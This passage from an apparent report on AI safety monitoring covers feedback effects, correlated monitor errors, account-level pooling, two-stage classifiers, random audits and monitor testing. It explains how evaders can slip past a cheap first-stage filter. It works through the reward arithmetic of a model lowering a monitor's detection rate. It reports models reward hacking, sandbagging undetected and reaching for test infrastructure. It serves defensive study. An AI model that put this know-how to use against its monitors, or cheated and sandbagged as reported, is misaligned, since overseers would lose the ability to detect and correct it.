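More feedback prevented more cheating but also created more pressure to evade the monitor. Small, infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating at all. With the largest proportional penalty, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. Dropping flagged outputs stopped models from learning to change the activations that a probe measured, but they could still learn kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Dropping flagged outputs made no difference when the monitor was a judge.

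In deployment, limiting feedback can conflict with being open to users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, users could not see some of its safeguards against helping to develop advanced language models. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", and that invisible ones could be narrower, so they produced very few false positives. After criticism, Anthropic decided to show users when it had flagged a request and passed it to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for its original choice and warned that users might see more false positives.

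Hiding verdicts let Anthropic use a narrower filter, but honest users couldn't tell when it had affected their answers. If verdicts are visible, evaders can test text against the monitor and see what passes. The developer can make this testing less useful by limiting repeated attempts, which also stops an evader from working out a randomised threshold by averaging the results of many attempts.

An AI agent also learns about a monitor when the monitor blocks its action. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation after detecting a serious problem. Delaying the intervention makes it harder for the agent to tell which action was flagged, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For an action that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file, preventing the harm probably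 matters more than keeping the agent from learning what the monitor flags.

### Monitors that use different evidence

Using two monitors helps only if they miss different things. Suppose each misses a share m of bad outputs, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful outputs, and the system flags any output that either one flags. Together they miss 1% if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same outputs. Their false positives also combine, so two monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless outputs can together wrongly flag up to 2%.

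Cunningham and colleagues tested this with about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get dangerous information from a model. The errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, although all of them were trained on similar data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the text classifier worked much better than using either alone, while averaging the scores of two text classifiers helped only modestly.

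A monitor can also consider the model's answer together with the user's request, which can reveal a meaning that neither shows alone. Anthropic's older system used a separate classifier for each, while its replacement considers them together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. The rate roughly halved, but that estimate is uncertain because testers found only two weaknesses in the new system. The change also raised the cost of monitoring by 50%.

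OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous biology requests and trains its classifiers separately, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same requests. It also found that monitors with access to a model's actions detected sabotage much better than monitors with access only to its reasoning.

Wong and colleagues showed how much damage predictable errors do by simulating monitors whose errors were random. They flipped a fixed share of the correct labels at random, which left the model no pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training.

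The rewards explain why a monitor with random errors can work. Cheating earned 3.5 points if it passed, and a flag cost 3 points. Honest attempts earned 0.5 points for code that ran and another 3 if it was correct, which happened about 35% of the time. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average rewards were

cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

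If the model learned to reduce the detection rate to 50%, cheating would earn 3.5 − 0.5 × 3 = 2, and honesty would no longer earn more. The model couldn't learn to lower the detection rate this way if the monitor's errors were random.

The errors of real monitors always follow some pattern. Combining different monitors makes the pattern harder to exploit, but a developer who trains a model against the combined score puts pressure on all of them at once. More capable judges may also help. The four judges in Wong and colleagues' study were similarly accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. Reasoning before the verdict helped one judge and made another worse.

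### Pooling evidence about an account

Pooling evidence is most useful when harm takes many steps. OpenAI points out that a user can spread a harmful task across sessions or accounts so that each request is permissible on its own. It also argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help, so missing one answer matters less than missing a pattern of them. When an account reaches a certain level of risk, OpenAI may review it more thoroughly, apply stricter rules or ban the user.

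Suppose a monitor detects only 20% of one user's harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the developer reviews any account with at least five flags.

| User | Expected flags | Chance of a review |
|---|---|---|
| Makes 50 harmful requests | 10 | 98% |
| Makes 1,000 harmless requests | 1 | 0.4% |

The monitor would judge single requests poorly but separate these two users well. The calculation assumes that the flags are independent, but a user who finds a wording that the monitor always misses could make all 50 requests without a flag. Users can also split their requests among several accounts.

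Pooling also requires the developer to know which outputs belong together. Some requests made through OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so its misalignment monitor can't connect them. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each of their users, which allows OpenAI to act against one person without blocking the company.

If the model itself is suspected of misbehaving, the developer can pool outputs from all of its copies. Pooling works for frequent misbehaviour but is much less useful when bad outputs are very rare.

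### Two-stage monitoring

Two-stage monitoring uses a cheap check on every output and a strong check on those the cheap one flags. If the cheap check costs c per output, the strong check costs C, and a share e of outputs goes on to the strong check, the average cost per output is

c + eC

Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per output and the strong check costs 100. Using the strong check on a million outputs costs 100 million units. Running the cheap check on all of them and sending only 2% to the strong check costs 1 million units for the cheap check and 20,000 × 100 = 2 million for the strong one, or 3 million in total.

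The strong check also removes many false positives. Suppose 100 of the million outputs are bad, and 90 of them are among the 20,000 that the cheap check flags. If the strong check detects 95% of those 90 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 19,910, it flags about 86 bad outputs and 199 harmless ones. About 30% of its flags are correct, compared with 0.45% for the cheap check alone.

When a cheap check decides which outputs go to a stronger one, the stronger check can't catch anything the cheap one misses. If evasion reduces the number of bad outputs sent on from 90 to 20, the whole system detects at most 20, however good the stronger check is. Evaders therefore only have to get past the cheaper and usually weaker monitor. The total number of outputs sent on may hardly change, since nearly all of them are harmless.

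Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems that Anthropic had built. Testers tried to get detailed answers to dangerous questions past each one.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
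| Two stages, both text classifiers | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first stage has to use very little compute to save this much. In the system with two text classifiers, the smaller was about a third the size of the larger but used 77% of the total compute because it processed every exchange. A probe uses almost no compute by comparison. In a trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the system then combined the two scores.

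The cost savings are better established than the improvement in robustness. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,736 hours. If it had been exactly as vulnerable as the system with two text classifiers, there would still have been about a 50% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the main testing programme also defeated the two-classifier system on all the target questions, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

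Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds in tests that informed Google DeepMind's deployed monitors for Gemini. They passed requests with low probe scores, flagged those with high scores, and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either Flash or the probe alone. Another combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error were wide. This arrangement works well for accidental errors that score between the thresholds, but an evader who gets a very low score from the probe avoids Flash entirely.

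OpenAI's first stage has the simpler task of determining whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. It uses fast classifiers, some of which run on text and others on activations. If any of them flags the conversation, a reasoning model decides whether the content breaks a rule. To get past the first stage, an evader would have to hide the text's topic, which is probably harder than hiding its harmful purpose. A topic check also flags many harmless conversations, but the second stage can clear them.

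A broad filter is a nuisance to users if nothing corrects its false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to make Fable 5 switch to a less capable model. Anthropic says it deliberately started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it refined the classifier. Switching models disrupted users less than refusing would have, because they could still get an answer.

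### Random audits

A developer can find some of what the cheap check misses by sending a random sample of outputs to the strong check, whatever their scores. If the developer audits a share q of outputs, and v of all the outputs are violations, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵛ

Auditing a random 0.5% of outputs gives a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of sampling at least one of 1,000 violations, however they are worded. If there is only one violation, the chance is 0.5%. In the example with a million outputs, auditing 5,000 uses 500,000 units and raises the total from 3 million to 3.5 million.

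Sampling a violation is useful only if the reviewer recognises it. If the reviewer recognises a share d of sampled violations, qd replaces q in the formula.

| Violations | Chance of finding one if the reviewer recognises all | If the reviewer recognises half | If the reviewer recognises a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 92% | 39% |

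In one of OpenAI's tests, a production monitor that could see the full record of a model's work recognised almost none of the model's deliberate underperformance. Reviewers should therefore have evidence beyond the text, such as the user's request, the results of running any code, and alerts from other systems. In one of AISI's tests, for example, a model's attempt to reach the testing infrastructure from outside set off a security alert.

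Audits also help a developer estimate how many violations the monitor misses. If an audit of 0.5% finds four violations that the monitor hadn't flagged, the best estimate is that the monitor missed 4 / 0.005 = 800 in total. With only four cases, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 200 to 2,000, even if the reviewer recognises every violation. The developer can also use the four cases to retrain the monitor.

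Violations can be so rare that even a large audit finds only a few. Based on the kinds of conversation people had with an earlier model, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. That leaves about 1 violation in 2,100 outputs, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain two or three.

Audits do little to deter a single serious act. If an evader gains G when an act goes unnoticed and loses L when an audit reveals it, a 0.5% chance of an audit deters the act only if L is more than 199 times G. Developers have more reason to review everything when actions could do great harm. OpenAI applied its misalignment monitor to all tool use by its internal versions of Astra and to most tool use by customers, which it says took significant computing power. It had earlier monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About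 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest alert level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor flagged everything employees had reported separately, but employees may also have missed well-hidden misbehaviour.

### How to test a monitor

Tests of a monitor should give evaluators enough information to attack the monitor's weak points. OpenAI's internal testers could see the model's reasoning and the safeguards' policies, and its outside testers could see which stage had blocked an attempt. Real evaders would normally have neither advantage. Four outside companies found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found new ones, which it then addressed. One part of those searches used about 200,000 GPU-hours.

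A short test that finds no bypass is weak evidence that a monitor is robust, so evaluators should report how much effort a bypass takes. According to the UK government, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards and several hours for a later model's, about a 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable. Evaluators can also keep some attackers out of the monitor's development. OpenAI did this when it tested its model's refusals, taking half of the attack prompts from an automated attacker that hadn't supplied any training data.

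Evaluators should compare monitors' detection rates at the same false positive rate, because otherwise a monitor can seem robust simply by flagging more of everything. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 2% of honest solutions to programming tasks, then measured how many cheating attempts it detected. One benchmark had only 187 honest solutions, so about four of them determined the threshold. Testing a false positive rate of 0.1% properly takes many more harmless examples, since even 10,000 would produce only about ten false positives.

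Those examples should also resemble the outputs the monitor will check in use. Cunningham and colleagues set Anthropic's first two systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. So comparing systems at the same nominal refusal rate can still favour one of them.

Altered outputs should count as successful evasions only if they still do what the evader wants. Cunningham and colleagues graded each answer against a list of the details it should contain. An answer counted as harmful if it included at least half as many of these details as an unprotected model's answer, and a weakness counted as serious only if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions. They also measured part of the performance lost through disguise. Two ways of evading Anthropic's older system reduced Claude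 Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This difference is a reason to test many disguises, because the one that reduces performance least determines how much protection the monitor gives.

Developers need to repeat these tests whenever they update the model, even if the monitor stays the same. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because the activations differ. Text monitors don't need separate training, but a new model may write differently or have more control over its text. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol through its reasoning but easier to monitor through its actions, so testing only one kind of monitor would have misled a developer about how the update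 affected the other.
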